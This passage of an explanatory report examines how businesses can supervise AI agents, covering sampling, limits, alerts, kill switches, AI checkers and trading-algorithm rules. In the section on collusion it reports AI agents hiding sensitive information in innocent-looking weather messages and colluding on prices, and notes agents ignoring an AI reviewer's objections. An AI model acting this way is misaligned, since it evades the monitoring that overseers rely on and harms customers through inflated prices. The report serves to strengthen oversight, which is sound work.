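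Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, disputes how much this shows. By his reading of the results, recruiters made the right choice 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with an AI that was 75% accurate and 74.4% with one that was 85% accurate. The one-point difference between the two AI groups was barely statistically significant, and only on a measure that took account of the recruiters' confidence. The two groups also read slightly different descriptions of their AIs, so the wording could have affected them. The finding that people put in less effort with a better AI is probably more robust than the finding that they became less accurate.

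Collins argues that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, so the recruiters made its results about ten points worse. He would remove the recruiters altogether for a narrow prediction such as a maths score. Real hiring is rarely so narrow, and an employer may have legal reasons to involve a person, but a recruiter's approval doesn't necessarily make the predictions more accurate.

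### When a person and an AI do better together

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together.

To compare such different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

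| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Same comparison, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| Same comparison, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. In nearly all the experiments, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers think that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

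Two tasks with the same set-up illustrate this. The AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

The car-parts buyers fit this pattern, since they improved decisions about new products but worsened those about older ones. A business appointing a supervisor could likewise check whether she would do the task worse than the agent. If so, giving her the final say on every case will probably reduce accuracy, however conscientious she is.

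Across the experiments, two popular remedies, having the AI explain its advice and having it state how confident it was, did not measurably improve people's performance. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor advice even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

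The results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. The AI systems are also old now. The analysis left out tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, which matters for the kitchen shop because nobody can set 96,000 prices a day by hand.

### The cost of distrust

Supervisors can also trust software too little. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this tendency algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. If the kitchen shop's agent once listed a £300 mixer at £30, the manager may reject good prices for the next month.

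Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite later research in which people accepted an algorithm more readily if they could make small changes to its output. A shop could let its manager adjust any suggested price by a few per cent. This might keep her from rejecting the suggestions outright, but her adjustments may not improve the prices.

Distrusting an AI doesn't protect a supervisor from being influenced by it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In 2023, the centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to choose between applicants for jobs or loans. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game that tested whether they would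 repay money. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants. A third of the professionals decided alone, and the others saw grades for the applicants from one of two AIs. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality in its predictions and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" AI used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

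The participants did not follow either AI very often, and they followed both equally often. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers therefore concluded that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Yet the generic AI changed whom the professionals chose, even though they had been warned and could overrule it. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians.

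It is easier to be careless when choosing between strangers in an online experiment than when hiring a colleague, so these effects may differ in size in real workplaces. But in follow-up interviews, 13 participants gave reasons that could also apply at work. They put their employer's interests above their own idea of fairness, wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations show decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and continuously monitor outcomes.

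### How people supervise agents

The best data on supervising AI agents come from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes. They can instead let it work without approval, which moves them from in the loop to on the loop.

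According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times automatically approved all of its actions in about 20% of their sessions, while those with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, at a rate of about 9%, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

The two trends are compatible because users who approve every action can reject a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may also have learned to recognise problems. However, Anthropic cautions that part of the shift towards automatic approval may reflect users adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who like working with agents are also more likely to reach 750 sessions, so the difference between beginners and veterans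 may not come from experience alone.

Resilient Cyber's security newsletter *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the requests deserved approval. The users may have judged every request correctly if 93% were harmless, but if only one in a thousand was dangerous, they could have approved 93% overall and still approved every dangerous one.

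The study tracked what users did but didn't assess whether they were right to do it. There seem to be no comparable public data for agents that set prices or pay refunds. Such agents would probably be harder to supervise than coding agents, because a programmer can often run the code and see it fail, whereas a price that is 4% too high produces no error message.

### Can a duty to supervise make things worse?

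Some critics conclude from such evidence that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, an American scholar who studies governments' use of algorithms, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Policymakers rely on human oversight as a central safeguard against harmful algorithms.
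2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's errors.
3. Requiring oversight therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place.
4. The requirement nevertheless makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected, and they and their vendors can blame the supervisor when something goes wrong.
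5. Oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed systems instead of protecting people from them.

People can sometimes supervise AI well, so the second premise is too strong if it means they never can. The car-parts buyers improved decisions about new products, and people improved on the AI's classification of birds. The Parliament Magazine reports that child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But the evidence fits well with a weaker version, that people are unreliable supervisors unless someone has shown otherwise for the task in question. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, also warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes.

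There is less evidence for the fourth premise. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review by psychologists, explains that people often react more positively to AI when a human is involved, partly because they assume the human adds something valuable. This supports the claim that a supervisor makes a system look safer, but it doesn't show that oversight rules have led businesses or governments to adopt bad systems. That would be very hard to prove, since many would have adopted them anyway.

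The usual reply is that supervision can be designed and tested like any other safeguard. Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that organisations should rely on human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in that particular case. The Parliament Magazine calls for the law to require such tests.

A small business can run a basic test. The kitchen shop could take a copy of the manager's usual list of 200 suggested prices and add 20 deliberate errors, some large and some small, including a few false "was" prices. It would then count how many errors she corrects and how many good prices she changes. The second count is needed because she could catch all 20 errors by rejecting the entire list. If she finds only four, the owner knows that her approval is a weak safeguard and can change her workload, her review screen or the agent's limits, then test again.

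The test is limited because she may look harder if she knows about it, and because the shop can only plant errors it has thought of. It could not easily plant collusion, because nobody at the shop knows what the competitive price would be.

Green's proposal already includes much of this reply. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval before adopting the system. He objects to untested oversight. Businesses don't seek public approval for their software, so the equivalent for them would be a regulator that asks for test results, or a board that refuses to deploy an agent without them.

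Even a good result would not show whether a business should use the agent at all. A recruiter might catch 18 of 20 planted errors in a tool that scores applicants by their facial expressions. If facial expressions don't predict how well people do the job, the employer should stop using the tool anyway.

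## How can a few people supervise thousands of decisions?

Suppose the kitchen shop's agent reprices each of its 4,000 products ten times a day. Checking all 40,000 price changes at half a minute each would take 333 hours, and the shop has three people who can each spare half a day. They have to choose which prices to check and find some other way to control the rest.

The most detailed official advice on this problem is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that build or buy agents. IMDA revised it in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously watch everything an agent does at scale, and recommends limits set in advance, human approval for the most serious actions and automated monitoring. None of the framework's company examples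 concerns pricing, so a shop has to adapt the advice.

Checking a sample is reasonable for shelf prices but, under the ICO's draft guidance, not enough by itself for significant decisions about individuals.

### Limits set in advance

A limit stops a bad price before any customer sees it, no matter how the agent chose it. The kitchen shop could set a minimum and maximum price for each product, a maximum price change per hour, a cap on the agent's spending with suppliers, and a list of data the agent may not use.

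These limits work best when they are enforced outside the agent. If the manager tells the agent never to sell below cost, the agent may misread or ignore the instruction. If the shop's website rejects any price below the floor, the agent cannot publish one. IMDA prefers this second kind of control and gives the example of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out in total. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits.

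Limits miss every error that falls within them, and they can allow more than they appear to. An agent that raises a price by 5% every hour will more than triple it in a day, so an hourly limit needs a daily limit too. A £1,000 cap per order does not prevent ten orders of £900. A price floor of cost plus 10% fails if the recorded cost is wrong. If a mixer costs the shop £180 but the agent mistakes this for the price of a case of six, it records a cost of £30 each and the floor drops to £33. The floor should use a cost figure that the agent cannot edit.

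Limits can also block good decisions. If a supplier raises its price by a third, a price ceiling set before the increase may force the shop to sell at a loss. The manager should check how often the agent hits each limit. If it hits one often, either the agent or the limit is wrong.

A ban on certain data needs to be tested. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal agent at the Singapore property company City Developments. It logged in through accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about matters those users were not supposed to see, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. It then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. The kitchen shop could question its own agent about a rival's plans in the same way, but this would not show whether confidential data had already influenced a vendor's recommended price.

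### Approval above a threshold

IMDA suggests that a person approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of the ordinary. The software company Dayos took a similar approach with its agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection of them. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to handle the last 10%, such as security changes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in software licences, but IMDA's account gives no error rates, so it shows only that such a system is workable.

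Money is a better measure than percentage change for deciding which price changes need a manager's approval. If the agent prices a £50 kettle 4% too low and the shop sells 300 a week, it loses £600 a week. A 40% error on a £5 garlic press that sells twice a week costs £4 a week. A 5% threshold would send the garlic press to the manager and let the kettle through. The shop could instead multiply each price change by expected sales, and set the threshold so that about 200 changes a day need approval, as many as the manager reviewed before the shop had an agent.

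Errors below the threshold still get through, and people may learn where it is. If the agent pays refunds under £50 without human approval, some customers will discover that claims for £49 always succeed. Whoever samples refunds should look closely at those just below the threshold.

The shop also has to decide what happens when nobody answers a request. IMDA recommends blocking the action by default if supervisors are unreachable. For a price change, the old price then stays in place, which is usually safe unless the old price was the mistake.

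People who get too many approval requests start approving them without reading. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, stores some permissions for routine commands but requires new approval if a similar command looks suspicious. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced agents gradually, first to its own staff and on low-risk systems. It now lets its programmers run some of their agents' commands in a sealed-off environment without constant approval. A shop could likewise start with a few hundred cheap products and extend the agent's authority once it knows how often the agent makes mistakes.

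### What 1,260 checks can find

Suppose 0.1% of the agent's price changes are faulty, which is 40 a day. Three reviewers each check 420 randomly chosen changes, or 1,260 in total. At half a minute per check, this takes each reviewer three and a half hours.

If p is the share of faulty prices and n is the number of checks, the chance that no checked price is faulty is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one fault is therefore:

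1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^1,260 ≈ 72%

Reviewers may see a faulty price without recognising it. If they recognise only half the faults they see, p is effectively 0.05%, and the chance falls to about 47%.

| | Reviewers recognise every fault | Reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one fault in a day | 72% | 47% |
| Chance of finding at least one in five days | 99.8% | 96% |
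| Average number found per day, out of 40 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Within a week, the reviewers will almost certainly learn that the agent makes mistakes. But the daily sample contains only about 1.3 of the 40 faulty prices, and customers see the others. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often an agent goes wrong, but it misses most of the prices that need correcting. It is more useful if reviewers look for related errors each time they find one. For example, a reviewer who finds one mixer priced as a sixth of a case should check everything else from that supplier.

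Reviewers can find no faults in a sample even when many prices are faulty. If they recognise every fault and find none in 1,260 checks, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 0.24%, which could still mean 95 faulty prices a day. The sample must also be random, because reviewers who only check the morning's prices will miss afternoon faults that trigger no warning.

The reviewers can find far more faults by focusing on the price changes most likely to be wrong. Suppose that 24 of the 40 faults are among the 2,000 riskiest changes, such as those for new products or those close to a limit. If the reviewers spend 1,000 of their checks on this group, they will see 12 faults on average, nearly ten times as many as before. They should still spend the other 260 checks on a random selection of the remaining prices. These checks will find nothing on most days, but they can catch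 problems that nobody predicted. If a new kind of error affected 2% of apparently safe prices, 260 checks would almost certainly find at least one case.

IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. But if only one price in a thousand is wrong, even careful reviewers will rarely override the agent. The shop can test reviewers better by planting errors in the sample and measuring what share they catch.

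### Alerts and false alarms

Software can check all 40,000 changes as they happen and alert a person to the suspicious ones. But correct prices vastly outnumber faulty ones, so even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty prices and wrongly flags 1% of correct ones. Each day it would flag 36 of the 40 faulty prices and about 400 correct ones, so only one alert in twelve would be real. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 14 hours, and staff would soon learn to dismiss them.

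The shop could make the alert less sensitive. If it caught 60% of faults and wrongly flagged 0.1% of correct prices, staff would get 24 real warnings and 40 false ones a day, about two hours' work, but 16 faults a day would trigger no alert. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much money those 16 faults cost the shop. Combining signals can help, since an unusual price together with a surge in orders is much more likely to be a mistake than either alone. Alerts are still poor at catching slow changes, such as a margin that creeps up over three months.

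Each alert also needs someone to act on it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops held for NIST, the US standards agency, and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do once an anomaly appeared. IMDA recommends matching the response to the risk. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may require pausing the agent until a person has looked.

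At the kitchen shop, a serious alert could go to the manager on duty. If she did not answer within five minutes, the software would suspend the product and call the owner. This fails if the second person is also asleep or has no authority to change the price, so the shop should test it one night before relying on it.

### Stopping the agent

The cost of a fault depends on how long it lasts:

loss before a stop = loss per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to react)

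Suppose the agent misreads a supplier's list and offers the £180 mixer for £80. The shop loses £100 on each sale, or £200 a minute if bargain hunters place two orders a minute and the shop honours them. If the manager notices after 40 minutes and needs five more to act, the shop loses £9,000. An alert in the first minute would reduce the loss to £1,200. Halving the time she takes to act would save only £500, so the shop should first work on noticing sooner.

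It could also have the website suspend any product that receives 20 orders within an hour at an unusually low price. The loss would then stop at £2,000 even if nobody was awake, but the rule would occasionally interrupt a successful sale.

A kill switch stops an agent's actions at once, and European law already requires firms that trade by algorithm to have one. But switching off a shop's pricing agent leaves its last prices on the website, so the £80 mixer keeps selling. The switch therefore also needs to set a fallback price. The last price a person approved is a sensible choice, although it may be out of date. Cost plus a fixed margin is simple, but it would repeat the error if the recorded cost was wrong. When staff trust neither figure, they can take the product off sale.

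The switch should also hold any supplier orders and marketing emails that the agent has prepared but not sent. It should let the manager stop a single product, because she will hesitate to press a button that halts the whole shop. The switch helps only after someone has noticed a fault.

After an incident, the staff should establish the cause, look for the same fault elsewhere and repay customers who were overcharged. They should then change a limit or an alert and add the case to their planted errors. IMDA advises keeping records of failures in a form that nobody can delete, which also helps if a regulator asks for evidence. Incident reviews start only when someone reports a problem, so the shop can learn more by also examining near misses, such as prices that the floor blocked.

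### Checks aimed at collusion

Two agents that keep the price of a mixer at £60 instead of £50 would pass all these checks, because the price is within its limits, it hardly changes, and the margin looks healthy. The shop therefore needs separate checks for this kind of pricing. IMDA lists the possibility among the risks of agents but does not propose a specific test for it.

The shop can begin with the anti-collusion instruction that the CMA suggests. It might tell the agent to base prices on the shop's own costs, stock and demand, and never to raise a price in the hope that a rival will follow. This takes little effort, but the agent may not follow the instruction. It may also overreact, as GPT-5-mini did in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

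The shop therefore needs to test the wording of its prompt, which the CMA calls linguistic stress testing. An economist could have two copies of the agent compete in a simulated market where she can calculate the competitive price. She would run each of ten versions of the prompt 20 times and measure how far prices ended above the competitive level. If "protect our margins" leads to much higher prices than "win customers profitably", the shop should use the second. It should repeat the test whenever the prompt, the model or the data changes. The result may not hold in the real market, where rivals use other software and customers behave less predictably.

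For the real market, the shop can look for a rough benchmark. It could borrow the method of the German petrol station study and compare how margins changed after it introduced the agent, depending on how many rivals sell each product:

| Products | Hypothetical change in margin |
|---|---|
| No rival sells them | +2 percentage points |
| Ten or more rivals sell them | +2 percentage points |
| One rival sells them | +9 percentage points |

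The large rise for products with a single rival is a reason to investigate, because better forecasting should have helped all three groups about equally. It is not proof, since a supplier may have cut its prices for just those products. The comparison also takes months of data, and customers may be paying too much in the meantime.

A shop can prevent some collusion by controlling the agent's input data. It can audit the agent's sources for confidential information. It can also limit how much the agent sees of rivals' public prices, which helped restore competition in Bichler and colleagues' experiments. However, an agent that cannot see rivals' prices will not notice when a rival undercuts it.

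If the agent can send messages to other companies' agents, blocking obvious secrets is not enough. The CMA cites research in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information, learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Limiting the pricing agent's messages to fixed forms, such as a product code and a quantity, leaves much less room to hide information than free text does. A shop whose agent only sets prices can block it from contacting rivals at all.

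### Can a second AI do the first check?

A second AI system could read all 40,000 price changes and pass the doubtful ones to a person. It can catch errors that are hard to write rules for, such as a listing that describes six glasses but gives the price of one. IMDA recommends using agents to monitor other agents as one form of automated supervision, and some companies already use AI checkers.

Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The system checks each answer using several numerical measures and a second model, which judges whether the answer addresses the question and agrees with the evidence. If an answer still fails after three attempts, the system stops trying. A financial institution used the agent to cut a task from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. At the payments company Ant International, workflows can compare an agent's response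 with those of other language models. IMDA describes both systems but doesn't report how many errors the checkers missed.

The main danger is that the agent and the checker make the same mistakes. Suppose a checker catches 80% of faults when it has good information. If it had good information about all of the day's 40 faults, it would miss eight. But if 20 of them come from a wrong supplier list that both systems use, and the checker catches only 10% of those, it will miss four of the ordinary faults and 18 of the shared ones, or 22 in total. A test with planted typing errors would not reveal this weakness, so the shop should also plant errors in the source data.

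A checker is more independent if it uses another company's model and different data, such as the supplier's original invoice. The business should probably withhold the agent's explanation from the checker, since it might bias the result. Even then, the two models may make the same mistakes because their developers trained them on similar text. For simple matters, such as whether a price is below cost, a fixed rule is cheaper and more dependable.

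The checker also needs the power to block a price, since some agents in Vaid's experiment ignored an AI reviewer's objections. A checker can be too lenient, as the "chief executive" agent in Anthropic's shop was, so people should sample the prices it passed as well as those it flagged.

NIST (2026) lists the balance between automated and human monitoring as an open question. The British regulators have raised the idea of "transparency agents" that would monitor and record transactions between other agents, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of their joint paper. For a shop, the sensible course is to add an AI checker to its limits and samples, and to reduce the human checks only if tests with planted errors show that the checker finds what people used to find.

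### When the agent comes from a vendor

Most firms buy their agents, so they cannot inspect the underlying model and may not see all of its instructions. The British regulators' paper divides oversight among the companies in the supply chain. As Digital Watch summarises it, the model's provider has a role in monitoring and emergency controls, the vendor adapts these to the product, and the business that uses the agent supervises it in operation.

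In practice, the business often lacks the information to do its part. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained of poor visibility into other companies' applications and of new releases that arrived faster than they could check them. The law firm Knights advises businesses to negotiate rights to audit their suppliers and to put problems right. IMDA also recommends settling security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract. For a pricing agent, useful terms would include:

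- a statement of where the data behind each recommendation comes from, including whether any of it comes from competitors
- notice before the vendor changes the model, the instructions or the default settings, and a way to delay or reverse the change
- a record of the agent's inputs and actions that the shop can download
- limits and a kill switch that the shop can operate without the vendor's help
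- a deadline for responding to incidents, and an agreement on who pays for the losses.

A shop with five employees is unlikely to get all of this from a large software company, and an audit right is of little use to a shop that cannot afford an auditor. But the shop does not need the vendor's consent to enforce price floors in its own website software, keep its own price history or cut off the agent's access to the website. It can also keep 200 past pricing situations with sensible answers and run them through the agent after every update. If the vendor will not explain where its data comes from, the shop can follow IMDA's advice to find an alternative or give the agent a smaller job.

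Certification might eventually spare small firms some of this work, but the relevant standards are incomplete. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A vendor's certificate under that standard is evidence that the vendor manages AI in an orderly way, but not that its AI sets accurate prices.

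Two drafts deal with human oversight more directly. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is for organisations of all types. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard, is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Its public consultation closed on 7 October 2026.

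NIST began a programme on standards for AI agents in February 2026, as Werner (2026) reported in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the programme's topics include how to identify agents, limit their permissions and test them. In the meantime, a buyer can ask for the vendor's own test results, including how many planted pricing errors the product caught and how many correct prices it flagged.

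## What do the rules for trading algorithms show?

Standards for supervising AI agents are still incomplete, but trading firms have had binding rules on supervising automated software for more than a decade. A trading algorithm decides at least part of an order to buy or sell an investment, such as the price, size or timing. It can send orders far faster than anyone could approve them, so staff rely on limits, alerts and a kill switch, much as the kitchen shop's manager does. Regulators have inspected some of these firms and published what they found.

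### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

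The software that failed ran on eight servers, splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

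Power Peg was also broken. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted how many shares of an order had been traded, and had not tested the function again. Without the count, the eighth server couldn't detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

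Over the next 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alert, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

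Knight also had no procedure for such an emergency. Its engineers looked for the cause while the software kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started running Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that the engineers had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Knight had people supervising its trading system throughout, and they noticed the problem early. But they had no screen that showed what was wrong and no instruction to stop first and investigate later.

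In 2011 Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and decided that they met the SEC's rule. The department mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order software malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk accidentally used test data in the real market. The firm fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders.

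The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million and required it to pay an independent consultant to review its controls. The fine was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost, so fear of a fine can hardly have been its main reason to be careful. When a firm's mistakes cost its customers money rather than the firm itself, it has less reason to look for them, and outside supervision matters more.

### What the American rule requires

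Knight was the first firm the SEC punished under rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and most of it had applied for about a year when Knight's software failed. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that reject orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must also keep a written description of these controls and review at least once a year whether the controls work.

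The chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that this was an unintentional drafting error that he had not noticed. A chief executive's signature is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless someone has tested the controls. The *Market Access Rule* guide from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the certificate. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register with it.

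### What the European rule adds

The American rule mostly leaves staffing to the broker. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), often called RTS 6, sets much more specific staffing requirements. A firm that trades by algorithm must employ enough staff who understand its systems and trading strategies, how to monitor and test them, and its legal obligations. It must define the skills these employees need, keep those skills up to date through continuous training suited to each person's job, and evaluate them regularly. The regulation sets no minimum number of staff or hours of training.

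Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. They must be able to use the kill switch themselves or reach someone who can at any time. Risk and compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. The AI Act requires overseers to have similar knowledge and authority, but the trading rules also cover the colleagues who check the overseers.

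Several other provisions deal with failures like Knight's:

| What happened at Knight | What the EU regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the technician's work | A person chosen by senior management authorises each substantial update, and the firm records who made and who approved it |
| Staff ignored 97 emails | Alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event, and a process for acting on them |
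| The screen did not show or enforce the account's limit | Automatic blocks on orders that threaten the firm's own risk limits |
| The software repeated its orders endlessly | Automatic shutdown after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee restarts it |
| Engineers investigated while the software kept trading | A kill switch, a policy on using it and arrangements for shutting the algorithm down |

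The automatic shutdown would probably have helped Knight most, because it works even if nobody notices the fault. A manager could have authorised the update without finding out that one server lacked it. The kill switch cancels orders that have not yet led to a trade, so it could not have reversed the millions of trades already made.

The regulation also requires firms to test new algorithms separately from the live market and then introduce them under cautious limits. While an algorithm trades, it must be monitored by both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to that trader. The firm must test whether they can reach each other in an emergency outside trading hours.

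Once a year, the firm assesses its own algorithms, controls and compliance, which includes testing whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The risk function writes the report, the firm's internal auditors, if it has any, check it, and senior management approves it. This involves more people than Knight's certificate did, but they could all still miss the same fault.

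These provisions remain in force in the EU. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the FCA still inspects firms against it. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026), the FCA opened a consultation on related market rules in July, so British firms should watch for amendments.

### A trader's click does not change the rules

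In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, published its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which explains how it expects national supervisors to apply the regulation. According to ESMA, an order counts as algorithmic if software chose its price, size or timing, even if a trader approves it before it goes out. A trading firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having a person approve each order. By contrast, meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR and California's rules.

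ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override on their own, from soft blocks, which are warnings they may dismiss. Any change to a hard block should involve the risk and compliance functions. Dismissing a soft block should preferably take a deliberate step, such as entering the order again. By contrast, the design used by the hotels in Garcia and colleagues' study made a recommended price easier to accept than to change. A shop could prevent its manager from approving a price below cost on her own, and ask her to retype any price that is merely unusual.

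The briefing also covers AI, which the regulation does not mention. ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It suggests they consider new tests after retraining a model or replacing a data supplier, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A firm that buys its software must be able to suspend it without the vendor's consent.

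Little is known about how well these rules work for AI agents. Few of the firms in the Bank of England's survey let agents execute trades, so most experience with the rules comes from more conventional software.

### What inspectors found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten trading firms of different sizes through their latest self-assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings. All ten had adequate automatic limits on their orders, and their self-assessments were generally better than those the FCA had seen in 2018.

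Many of the weaknesses concerned people. In some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded. Some self-assessments left out compliance training, although the regulation requires it. In some cases, nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the limits. Sometimes a few employees had to investigate many alerts about possible market abuse. Some firms that used other companies' algorithms did not understand well how these had been developed, and shops that buy a pricing agent have the same problem.

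Binding rules therefore seem to have been more reliable at getting firms to set automatic limits than at getting them to have knowledgeable supervisors. This conclusion is tentative because ten firms are a small sample and the FCA rarely gave numbers for its criticisms. It is also easier to prove that a limit exists than that an employee understands it.

The FCA also found good practices. Some firms rechecked a random selection of alerts that staff had already closed, and a shop could do the same with refund complaints. Others looked for important software changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. The regulator gave every firm individual feedback. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it also used attestations (formal assurances from a firm) with two of the ten firms to make sure they improved.

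European supervisors reached a similar conclusion about limits when they jointly inspected firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, following a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. ESMA reports that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but how they set and managed them varied and was "not always robust".

Firms still have problems with trading controls. The FCA's *Wholesale banks supervision* (2026), updated on 2 November, lists algorithmic trading controls first among the areas where firms and markets need to become more resilient. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the regulator had found failures that led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions, both of which Knight had in 2012.

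This evidence does not show how many accidents the rules have prevented, because inspectors mostly see the failures that remain and there is no comparable group of firms without rules. The rules do not prevent every accident, since Knight failed while the American rule was in force and the Nordic crash came four years after the European rule took effect.

### How much of this would suit a shop or a lender?

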